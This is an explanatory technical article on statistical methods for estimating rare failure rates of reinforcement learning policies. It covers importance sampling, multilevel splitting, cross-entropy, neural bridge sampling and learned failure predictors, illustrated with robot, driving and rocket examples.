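# Estimating how often a reinforcement learning policy fails, with few test runs

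## Why counting failures takes so many episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes at each moment to an action. Engineers train policies to balance robots, steer cars and manage radio networks, and they want to know how often a policy will fail before deploying it. A good policy rarely fails, so measuring its failure rate takes many test runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car maker that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. That maker should release the car only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, and ordinary testing needs at least that many miles to check.

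A proof would be better than a count of failures, and formal verification can sometimes provide one by reasoning about a mathematical model of the system. But it has to consider every possible execution, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, judge neural networks with millions of parameters generally too large for it. The alternative is black-box testing, which means running the policy, recording the outcomes, and analyzing them statistically. It is also the only option when a vendor delivers the policy as a sealed program or a remote service, which vendors often do to protect their intellectual property (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026, *CORE-RL*).

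### What the failure rate measures

For example, a policy might have to keep a simulated robot standing. An episode, or run, is one trial in which the simulator puts the robot in some posture, the policy moves its joints for a while, and the robot ends up either upright or on the floor, which counts as a failure. The initial posture is the starting condition. Disturbances are random influences on the robot during the episode, such as shoves, gusts and noise in the joint sensors. The operating distribution gives the probability of each starting condition and each disturbance in real use. The failure rate, p, is the probability that an episode drawn from the operating distribution ends in failure.

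The tester must define failure before counting failures. GS and colleagues warn that a policy that ends every episode immediately breaks no safety limit but also does no work, so they count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. For the robot, it is enough to define failure as the head dropping below a set height. The failure rate p depends on both the policy and the operating distribution. The same robot can fail at different rates on a laboratory floor and on the deck of a ship, and misjudging how often gusts occur makes the estimate of p wrong.

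How many runs a tester can save depends on how much of the randomness the tester controls. The tester can set the starting condition. Disturbances arise inside the simulator, and only some simulators expose them so that the tester can replace a random gust with a chosen one. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test of a driving policy in which the testers controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Nobody controls the remaining randomness. Uesato and colleagues place everything except the starting condition in this last category, and assume that the experimenter can neither observe nor set it.

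These boundaries depend more on the test equipment than on the robot. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, treat the random seed, the number from which a program generates its randomness, as one more input, which formally turns a random program into a deterministic one. With the seed, a tester can replay any fall exactly, but it is hard to use the seed to steer tests towards new falls, because neighbouring seeds generally produce unrelated gusts.

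In symbols, let x be the starting condition, d the disturbances and z the uncontrolled remainder, and let c(x, d, z) equal 1 if the episode ends in a fall and 0 if it does not. Then p is the average of c over the operating distribution and the remaining randomness:

p = E[c(x, d, z)]

### The error of a plain count

To estimate this average with plain Monte Carlo, the tester runs N independent episodes from the operating distribution, counts the failures and divides by N.

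The error follows in a few lines. Each episode contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Since 1 squared is still 1, its mean square is p as well, and its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent episodes divides the variance by N, which gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). An error of one in a million is trivial when p is one in ten and ruinous when p is itself one in a million, so the useful quantity is the error as a fraction of p:

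relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

When p is small, this relative error is very nearly 1/√(pN), where pN is the number of failures the tester expects to see. The precision of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and reducing it to 1% requires ten thousand.

Uesato and colleagues tested simulated humanoids, one of which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. For p = 1/110,000, a relative error of 10% requires (1 − p)/(p × 0.1²) episodes, or about 11 million. On their equipment the expected wait for a single fall was 77 hours, so a hundred falls would take about 320 days. Even then the estimate lands within 10% of the truth only about two times in three, since 10% is one standard error. To land there 95% of the time takes some 42 million episodes. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, use Chebyshev's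 inequality, which does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve, and their formula asks for 220 million. (They reserve the term "relative error" for the single-run figure √((1 − p)/p), so a reader comparing formulas has to divide theirs by √N.)

### When no run fails

Few testers run 11 million episodes. With far fewer, the most likely result is no failures, which makes the plain estimate of the failure rate zero. The chance that N independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is close to e^(−pN). With p = 1/110,000, a test of 10,000 episodes has a 91% chance of no falls. A test of 300,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training took, still has about a 6.5% chance of none.

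A run of N episodes without a failure puts an upper limit on p. If p were large, N successes in a row would be unlikely, so the tester can solve for the value of p at which their probability is only 5%. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300,000 episodes without a fall, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the robot falls at most once in 100,000 episodes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and adds that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not show that the drug never causes it.

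The same logic applies when there are a few failures. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, whose upper limit is the failure rate at which so few failures would have a probability of only 5% (or whatever level the tester picks). They reject the textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, because near p = 0 it too often excludes the true rate, and it has zero width when there are no failures. A few failures still leave much uncertainty about the rate. For example, three falls in 300,000 episodes give a best estimate of 1 in 100,000 and a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 1 in 485,000 to 1 in 34,000. These calculations assume independent episodes, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each one.

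| Failure rate p | Expected episodes to the first failure | Clean episodes to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than p | Episodes to measure p with 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 110,000 | 330,000 | 11 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Showing that a failure rate lies below some limit thus takes about 1/33 as many episodes as measuring a rate of that size to within 10%. A lenient limit requires very few, since 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the rate is at most 5%. But the policy has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. A robot that falls on average once in 110,000 episodes gets through 330,000 without a fall only 5% of the time, and a robot ten times more reliable still falls at least once in about a quarter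 of such tests.

### Finding one failure and estimating the rate

An engineer who only wants to debug the robot can stop at the first fall. The 2020 survey by Corso and colleagues separates three tasks: falsification, which looks for any disturbances that make the system fail; most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the most probable of those disturbances; and failure probability estimation. Ray and Thakkar use an airliner's terrain warning system to illustrate the difference between finding failures and estimating their probability. Suppose testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby terrain at which the alarm comes too late. The certification authority then knows that the fault exists, but still doesn't know how often the fleet flies into that combination.

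A search that finds failures quickly can be a bad way to measure how often they happen. If the tester knew the chance of failure from every starting condition, the quickest search would repeat the riskiest one until the policy failed, as Uesato and colleagues state. With the robot, that search might produce repeated falls to the left from one awkward crouch and never show that the robot also falls to the right. Published search methods also tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). An estimate of p has to include every failure mode, meaning every distinct way of failing, and weight each by how likely it is. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes, however, that a method that estimates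 the failure rate also finds failures along the way, and can then pick out the most likely one.

### Testing risky episodes and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes failures commoner during the test and then undoes the distortion arithmetically. From here on let x stand for everything the tester can set, which may include disturbances, and suppose for the moment that this is all the randomness there is, so that x alone decides the outcome c(x). Let r(x) be the probability density of x in real use, and q(x) the density from which the tester draws instead, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

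p = ∫ c(x) r(x) dx = ∫ c(x) · [r(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from q, in which each failure counts for its importance weight, w(x) = r(x)/q(x), instead of 1. The tester draws N episodes from q, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by N. If the tester cannot control some of the randomness, the chance of failure given x replaces c(x) in the integral, and the estimate works the same way.

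Suppose the robot falls only when it starts in a deep lean, deep leans make up 1% of starts in real use, and one deep lean in 1,100 ends in a fall. The failure rate is then 1 in 110,000. If a tester starts half of the episodes in a deep lean, the robot falls once every 2,200 episodes on average. Each fall gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 0.02 × 1/2,200 = 1/110,000, which is correct. Observing a hundred falls then takes about 220,000 episodes instead of 11 million.

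Drawing only deep leans would halve the number of episodes again, to 110,000, but this works only if upright starts never lead to falls. If the robot occasionally falls from an upright start, this proposal will never sample that fall, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. For the estimate to be unbiased, meaning right on average, q(x) must be above zero for every x that can occur in real use and can lead to failure.

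Meeting the condition gives little protection in a short test. Suppose the tester draws an upright start once in a thousand episodes, to be safe. A fall from one of these starts has weight 0.99/0.001 = 990. In a test of 110,000 episodes, a single such fall adds 0.9% to the estimate, nearly a thousand times the rate of 1 in 110,000. The estimate is too low until such a fall happens, and then far too high. It is right only when averaged over many repetitions of the whole test.

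The best possible proposal, when the tester controls everything random, follows from the same formula. It draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability in real use:

q*(x) = c(x) r(x) / p

Under q*, every episode fails and every weight r(x)/q*(x) equals p, so the estimate has no variance and one episode is enough. Testers can't use q* directly, because writing it down requires p and a complete list of the failures, but they can try to approximate it. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) stresses that a proposal close to q* can beat sampling from the true distribution.

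A tester who controls less of the randomness in an episode needs more episodes, even with the best proposal. In the example, the tester who sets only the posture needs at least 110,000 episodes for a 10% error, because only 1 in 1,100 deep leans ends in failure, whatever the proposal. This minimum no longer applies if the simulator also lets the tester set the gusts. The tester can then choose gusts that topple the robot, and the weights account for how improbable those gusts were.

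Lam and Meesena write that the number of runs needed for a plain count grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure probability. In favourable settings, the number needed for a well-designed variance reduction method grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. They caution that such methods are very sensitive to the problem and can do very badly when poorly tuned.

There are two main ways to reduce the number of runs. Reweighted sampling runs more episodes where failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Methods that work up to rare failures in stages are similar, because they also make failures more common by a known or estimated factor and then divide by it. The other way is to use a surrogate, a fast model that the tester fits to past runs and uses to predict the outcomes of new ones. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty for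 each prediction. Averaging the predictions over the operating distribution takes almost no computation, so the tester can reserve real episodes for the places where its predictions are uncertain.

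## Reaching rare failures in stages

Falls are rare, but the situations that lead to them are more common. Suppose one run in ten contains a bad lean, one bad lean in ten turns into a stagger, and one stagger in ten ends in a fall. The robot then falls in one run in a thousand. A tester who can start new runs from a lean or a stagger can estimate each fraction with only a few hundred runs, then multiply the three to get the fall rate.

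This requires a failure score, a continuous measure of how close a run came to failure. For the robot, the score can be the lowest height that its head reached. Let s(x) be the score of run x, with low values dangerous, and let the run count as a failure when s(x) ≤ γ. The tester picks a descending series of thresholds, L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = γ. A run that gets below L₂ has also got below L₁, so the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

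p = P(s ≤ L₁) · P(s ≤ L₂ | s ≤ L₁) · … · P(s ≤ γ | s ≤ L_{K−1})

### Subset simulation and multilevel splitting

Structural engineers call the resulting method subset simulation, and a closely related family goes by the name multilevel splitting. Both belong to sequential Monte Carlo, the general term for methods that move a population of samples through a series of distributions. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe a version that chooses its thresholds along the way:

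1. Draw N runs from the operating distribution and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that a fixed fraction of the runs, such as the worst tenth, lies beyond it. If this threshold would be stricter than γ, use γ.
3. Record the fraction of runs beyond the threshold.
4. Discard the other runs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
5. Change each copy at random, keeping it beyond the threshold.
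6. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches γ, then multiply the recorded fractions.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same scheme to language models.

The changes in step 5 must leave the survivors in the proportions in which they occur in real use. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes each new sample by modifying the previous one. From a surviving run with input x, the tester proposes a nearby input x′ and runs the policy on it. If the score is back above the threshold, the tester rejects x′ and keeps x. Otherwise the tester accepts x′ with probability min(1, r(x′)/r(x)), where r is the density in real use. (This simple rule assumes that a step from x to x′ is as likely as the step back.)

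The procedure works poorly when the tester can't set the gusts. A rare gust may have nearly toppled the robot in the original run, but the modified run gets new gusts, which are probably mild, so the tester rejects nearly every change. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) avoids this problem by branching in the middle of a run. The simulator saves its state when a run first crosses a threshold, and new runs resume from that state with fresh randomness. A tester could save the robot in mid-stagger and continue from there ten times, with different gusts each time. The tester never has to choose a gust, but the simulator must be able to save and restore its complete state, including any memory inside the policy.

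### A rate of one in a million in six stages

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the tester splits it into six stages, each with a conditional probability of 0.1 and 1,000 runs. The formula for a plain count gives each stage a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the stages are independent, the squared relative error of the product is very nearly the sum of these, 6 × 0.009 = 0.054. The relative error is then √0.054, or about 23%, from 6,000 runs. A plain count would need 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054) runs, or about 18.5 million, to reach the same error.

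The fraction of 0.1 is conventional, and moderate changes to it have little effect on the error. With the same 6,000 runs, twenty stages with a fraction of 0.5 give an error of 26%, and three stages with a fraction of 0.01 give 39%.

Real errors are larger because the runs are not independent. López and Azarbahram use the same sum and note that it ignores the dependence between stages. In the example, only 100 runs survive each stage, and the next 1,000 descend from them. Ten slightly different versions of one stagger carry less information than ten unrelated staggers. If the correlation makes 1,000 runs carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error doubles to 46%. A plain count would need 4.6 million runs to match that error.

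The tester can weaken the correlation by changing each copy several times before using it, but every change requires another run. With ten changes for each of the 900 replaced runs, the six stages take 46,000 runs instead of 6,000. The chains can also converge slowly when a run depends on very many random inputs. Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026) warn in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* that even chains designed for such problems can still take a great deal of computing time if the simulator is slow.

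Correlation can also hide a failure mode. Suppose the robot can fall to the left or to the right. Small changes cannot turn a deep lean to the right into a deep lean to the left, because the postures in between are upright and lie above the threshold. If the few survivors of an early stage all lean right, no later run will fall to the left. The estimate then omits falls to the left, and nothing in the output shows that they are missing. Norden and colleagues caution that the number of samples and the movement of the chains limit which failure modes splitting can find.

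Researchers tested splitting on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that combines neural networks for perception with a conventional planner. In simulated highway traffic, they estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. That failure rate is high by road safety standards, so the result shows a saving only for moderately rare failures.

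López and Azarbahram estimated rarer failures, though in a simulated wireless network instead of a trained policy. The network fails if its delay stays above a limit, 100 milliseconds by default, for five seconds. They gave splitting and plain Monte Carlo the same budget of five million simulated time steps, enough for about 4,167 complete runs. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo cannot measure a rate below about 1 in 4,000. Splitting gave better estimates for rates below about 1 in 1,000, and still produced estimates where plain Monte Carlo observed no failures.

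These estimates are rough. Each stage could stop after 20 successful crossings and at least 100 attempts, and stopping on a success biases the estimate upwards. According to formulas López and Azarbahram derive, the bias is at most 5% per stage, or 22% over their four stages, and the relative error is up to about 45%. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁶, but too coarse to compare two similar systems.

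### The cross-entropy method

Splitting ends with a collection of failed runs. The cross-entropy method uses similar stages to fit a proposal for importance sampling. The tester chooses a family of distributions q_θ, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre θ, and begins with the operating distribution or something close to it. As Corso and colleagues set it out, each round has four steps:

1. Draw N runs from the current proposal and compute their importance weights w(x).
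2. Sort the runs by score.
3. Set the threshold at the worst fraction ρ of the runs, or at γ if the runs already reach that far.
4. Refit θ to the runs beyond the threshold, counting each in proportion to its weight.

The refit chooses the θ that maximizes the sum of w(x) log q_θ(x) over the runs beyond the threshold. This brings q_θ as close as its family allows to the operating distribution restricted to those runs, in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Without the weights, the fit would describe the failures common under the last proposal instead of those common in real use.

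For example, suppose each run has one gust, its strength follows a standard bell curve, and the robot falls when the gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. That happens about once in a million runs. With ρ = 0.1 and no sampling noise, the first threshold is 1.3, and the mean of the gusts beyond it is 1.8, so the refit moves the centre of the proposal from 0 to 1.8. The next three thresholds are 3.0, 4.6 and 4.75, and they move the centre to 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9 in turn. With the last proposal, more than half of the runs end in a fall. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs from that proposal, compared with 100 million for a plain count.

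One bell curve fits this example because all the failures lie on one side. If strong gusts from either direction topple the robot, a single curve must either center on one direction or spread over both, including the harmless gusts in between. Corso and colleagues instead draw samples from several proposals and divide r(x) by the proposals' average density to get the weight. If one of M equally used proposals is the operating distribution, no weight can exceed M. A fall that is very unlikely under the other proposals then no longer gets a weight in the hundreds.

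*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to two learned driving policies. One steered using laser range measurements, and the other also used camera images. Each drove about 2 km of a simulated California motorway among five cars controlled by neural networks trained on recorded human driving. The tester controlled around 500 numbers, including the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 network weights that affected how the other cars drove. Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision. Under the fitted proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it were 20% faster. Across the experiments, sampling from the proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo.

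The method saves fewer runs once those used for fitting are counted. For the laser policy, 1.3 million plain runs gave a rate of 12.4 ± 3.1 per million for the rarest event (margins are standard errors). The fitted proposal gave 19.8 ± 8.9 per million from 100,000 runs, and the same number of plain runs gave 20 ± 14. But fitting took another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Using all 600,000 as plain runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of the fitted proposal. For the camera policy, fitting took only 20,000 runs. A further 50,000 runs gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 plain runs, so the method was worth using here.

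There are also signs that the proposal missed some dangerous events. For a more common event with the laser policy, the proposal's estimate was 1,080 ± 95 per million, while the 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330 ± 32, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera policy, the proposal's estimates were below the plain count at all four thresholds that O'Kelly and colleagues report. The thresholds share the same runs, so this is weaker evidence than four separate tests, but a proposal that rarely samples some failures would produce this pattern.

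### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard thresholds of splitting with a gradual penalty. Each stage has its own unnormalized density:

ρ_β(x) = r(x) · exp(−β · max(s(x) − γ, 0))

At β = 0, this distribution is the operating distribution. As β grows, the density of every safe run shrinks, fastest for the safest runs, until the distribution consists almost entirely of failures. The algorithm raises β in steps, choosing each step so that the distributions at neighbouring stages overlap.

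Because the penalty changes smoothly, the chains can use the gradient of the score, the direction in which a small change to the input brings the run closer to failure. A neural network called a normalizing flow also learns to reshape the samples into a standard bell curve, where chains move easily. To get p, the algorithm uses samples from each pair of neighbouring densities to estimate the ratio of their total masses. It then multiplies all the ratios together and multiplies the result by the fraction of final runs that fail.

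Sinha and colleagues compared the method with plain Monte Carlo and adaptive multilevel splitting, using the same number of runs for each. One test used MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must climb a hill. Earlier researchers had formally proved that a neural-network controller always succeeds when the car starts at rest from a range of positions. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed 16 times per million runs. The other tests used two designs of a rocket landing in gusty wind, with 100 random inputs, and two learned policies for a car-racing game, where 24 random inputs set the shape of the track.

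The table gives relative errors over ten repetitions, converted from the squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report. The expected errors come from the formula 1/√(pN).

| System | Failures per million runs | Runs | Plain count, expected | Plain count, measured | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 16 | 101,000 | 79% | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 | 91,000 | 69% | 105% | 18% | 10% |
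| Rocket 2 | 240 | 71,000 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing, AttentionAgent | 25 | 91,000 | 66% | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing, WorldModel | 9.5 | 101,000 | 102% | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every test. Splitting helped greatly with the rockets and hardly at all elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues report that splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on MountainCar, and they attribute this to a failure region so thin and sharply curved that the chains barely move. But plain Monte Carlo probably came close by chance in those ten repetitions, since its expected error was 79%, so it is safer to conclude only that splitting gave no clear advantage there.

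The racing policies show why rare failures must be measured separately from average reward. Their average rewards were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but one policy had a catastrophically low reward more than twice as often as the other. Even the best method measured these rates only to within 35–48% with about 100,000 runs. The reference rates are also uncertain, because 2 million plain runs produced only about 50 failures of one policy and 19 of the other. The racing errors therefore measure only the scatter between repetitions, not bias.

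The method also needs gradients, which many simulators do not provide. For the racing game, Sinha and colleagues had to fit a Gaussian process to past runs and take the gradients from that. On a synthetic problem, they found that plain Monte Carlo was more efficient than any of the staged methods for failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

### What the failure score has to do

All these methods assume that the score gets worse on the way to failure. A yes-or-no outcome violates this assumption. If the tester records only whether the robot fell, and p is 10⁻⁶, the first 1,000 runs will almost certainly all have the same score. The tester then can't pick out a worst tenth to keep, so the method reduces to plain Monte Carlo.

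A score that gives warning of only some failures is more dangerous, because the method still returns a plausible number. Suppose 70% of the robot's falls begin with a lean, but in the other 30% a knee joint locks while the robot is upright. If the score is head height, a run in which the knee locks ends with the head on the floor, but runs with slightly different inputs look completely safe, so the stages never lead there. With p = 10⁻⁶, the estimate will usually be about 0.7 × 10⁻⁶. In about 3 tests out of 10,000, however, one of the first 1,000 runs contains a locked knee. Copies of that run fill the population within three stages, and the estimate comes out near 1 in 1,000. As with a poor proposal in importance sampling, the estimate is right only on average over many tests.

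The score can also bias the search toward certain kinds of failure. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car. A car that scrapes the tested car's side gets closer to that centre than one that hits a bumper, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than front- or rear-end crashes and were frequent among the most extreme events.

Sometimes a better score is easy to construct. In the wireless network, delay alone would be a poor guide, because failure also depends on how long the delay lasts. López and Azarbahram therefore let the score rise with the delay up to the limit, and then with the time spent above it. Norden and colleagues suggest testing with several measures of risk, because any single measure introduces a bias. The tester can also compare the staged estimate with a plain count at a mild threshold, where both are feasible. A disagreement reveals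 a problem, but agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate accounts for failures that appear without warning.

When nobody knows what to measure, a program can learn the score from examples. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to place each input in a space where failures and successes lie apart, then score new inputs by how near they are to the failures. The score is valid if the share of true failures rises as the threshold tightens. They tested it on an image classifier that sometimes misclassifies distorted handwritten digits, because they could get its true error rate from plain Monte Carlo. With the learned score, the mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with traditional subset simulation, even after a grid search for the latter's best settings.

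Wang and colleagues can also correct a score that marks the wrong region. If A is the region that the score marks as failure, then

p = P(A) × precision / recall

where precision is the fraction of runs in A that really fail, and recall is the fraction of all failures that lie in A. For example, if A has probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.8, then p is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. But both the score and the recall come from failures that someone has already collected and labelled. If the collection contains no locked knees, the measured recall will be too high and the estimate of p too low. And if the policy has never failed in testing, there is no collection to learn from.

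## Choosing starting conditions with a learned failure predictor

A policy that has never failed in testing has usually failed many times in training. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, used those training failures to build a failure predictor, a function f(x) that estimates the probability that an episode from starting condition x ends in failure. The tester runs more episodes from starting conditions where f(x) is high, then reweights the outcomes to correct for the uneven sampling. The method works with yes-or-no outcomes, so it needs no failure score. But gusts and sensor noise still vary randomly during each episode, which limits how much the method can reduce the number of test runs.

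### The best proposal when the tester controls only the start

Suppose first that f is exactly right. With any proposal q that covers all the failures, the weighted failures average p per run, so the variance depends on q only through the average squared contribution of a run:

∫ r(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how small this integral can get. Let E[√f] be the average of √f over the operating distribution. Then

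(E[√f])² = (∫ r√(f/q) · √q dx)² ≤ ∫ r² f/q dx · ∫ q dx

The last integral is 1, because q is a probability density. The average squared contribution is therefore at least (E[√f])², and it equals that value when q is proportional to r√f. This gives the best proposal and the smallest possible variance:

q*(x) = r(x) √f(x) / E[√f]

smallest variance per run = (E[√f])² − p²

A start that is 100 times as risky as another should get only 10 times as many runs, relative to how often each occurs in real use. The ratio is a square root because the tester needs more runs where outcomes vary more, and a yes-or-no outcome with a small failure chance f has a standard deviation of about √f. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) proves a version for any numerical outcome, such as the cost of a crash, in which the square root of the average squared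 outcome replaces √f. Uesato and colleagues list that case as an open question.

If the start alone decides the outcome, f is 0 or 1 everywhere, so √f equals f and E[√f] equals p. The smallest variance is then zero, as with the perfect proposal for a tester who controls everything. If every start is equally risky, f equals p everywhere and the smallest variance is p − p², the same as for a plain count. Choosing the starts doesn't reduce the variance in this case, because only the gusts determine whether a run ends in a fall.

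Most policies lie somewhere in between. Suppose 1% of the robot's starts are deep leans, which end in a fall once in 1,000 runs, and the rest are upright starts, which do so once in a million. The failure rate is then about 1 in 91,000, and deep leans account for 91% of the falls. The best proposal starts 24% of its runs in a deep lean and needs 1.4 million runs for a relative error of 10%. A plain count needs 9.1 million, or 6.4 times as many.

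Testing each start in full proportion to its risk saves no runs in this example. The tester would begin 91% of the runs in a deep lean, and a fall from an upright start would get 1,000 times the weight of a fall from a lean. Those few heavily weighted falls bring the variance back to that of a plain count. In general, a proposal proportional to r·f^α has an average squared contribution of E[f^α] · E[f^(1−α)]. When every start carries some risk, this equals p both at α = 0, which is plain Monte Carlo, and at α = 1, which is full proportion to risk. It is smallest at α = 1/2.

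### From the predictor to an estimate

Uesato and colleagues turn the predictor into an estimate as follows:

1. Draw a start x from the operating distribution.
2. Accept it with probability f(x)^α. Otherwise draw again.
3. Run one episode from the accepted start. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total S.
4. Repeat until T episodes have run.
5. Average f(x)^α over a very large number of fresh starts, without running any episodes. Call the result Z.
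6. Estimate the failure rate as ZS/T.

The first two steps are rejection sampling. The accepted starts have density r(x)f(x)^α/Z, so a failure from x should have weight Z/f(x)^α. The last step applies the factor Z to all the failures at once. When α = 1/2 and f is correct, this density is the best proposal.

In the example with deep leans, Z is about 0.0013, so the tester draws about 770 starts for each one accepted. This adds little time if rating a start is much faster than simulating an episode. Chen and Choe point out that the tester can compute Z as precisely as needed without running more episodes, so estimating Z adds almost no error.

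As long as f stays above zero wherever failures can happen, errors in f make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. Chen and Choe prove that if the predictor's mathematical form cannot match the true risk, the variance stays a fixed proportion above the minimum, however many runs are used.

Uesato and colleagues suggest a larger α when f is too high and a smaller one when f is too low. But if f is too high by the same factor everywhere, the factor cancels between Z and f(x)^α. Changing α therefore only helps when the ratio between f's values for risky and safe starts is wrong. For example, if f is too high for safe starts, a larger α reduces the number of runs that begin from them.

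### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

The obvious way to get a predictor is to fit f to the outcomes of some initial runs of the policy. Chen and Choe analyse this approach. They use some of the runs as a pilot sample, fit a regression to it, and draw the remaining runs from the resulting proposal. If the regression has the right form, the best pilot size grows as the two-thirds power of the total number of runs. Their version that assumes no particular form converges too slowly when there are more than about four input variables.

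Their main numerical examples use a failure probability of one half, but a pilot sample from a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes would probably contain no falls. Uesato and colleagues estimate that the cross-entropy method would also need far more than 300,000 episodes to find a good proposal for their humanoid.

They learn from earlier versions of the policy instead. During training, they record each episode's start x, its outcome and a description θ of the version that ran it. The description contains the training iteration and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise added to the actions. This noise helps a policy try new actions during training but also makes it fail more often. A neural network learns to predict the outcome from x and θ. The tester sets θ to describe the final policy and uses the network as f.

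A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the true chance of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

g depends on how hard the start is, and h on how error-prone the version is. If an earlier version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes contains 1,000 times as many failures, and the network can learn g about 1,000 times faster. It still can't learn h accurately for the final policy, which hardly ever fails. But h has the same value for every start, so an error in h changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the weights Z/f(x)^α.

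Real failures don't factor this neatly, because a policy can master some hard starts before others. A neural network can learn such changes if the training log contains enough examples. Uesato and colleagues also discard the early training episodes, when the policy fails very often, and keep the last 150,000 for a driving policy and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

### The driving and humanoid experiments

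Uesato and colleagues tested five policies on each of two tasks. In the driving task, the policy steers a simulated car around a track whose shape is set by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. In the humanoid task, the policy has to keep a body with 21 joint movements from falling. Each run starts from a posture that another trained policy had reached while staying upright.

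To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 starts for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran only the one that f rated riskiest, and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the weighted procedure and counted how often the result fell between a third and three times the true rate. They measured the true rate separately, with 5 million plain driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. The search results below are medians, with the range over the five policies in brackets.

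| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Saving in search | 198 times (65–250) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| The same, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
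| Saving in estimation | 14 times | 34 times |

The time savings are smaller because the predictor takes time to train. For the humanoid, training took 70 minutes and the search took 6, so the whole process was 61 times faster than random testing. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

A simpler way to use the same log is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, which is much faster than random testing but about 300 times slower than using the predictor. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies, because a policy can learn to handle particular starting conditions and still fail from similar ones.

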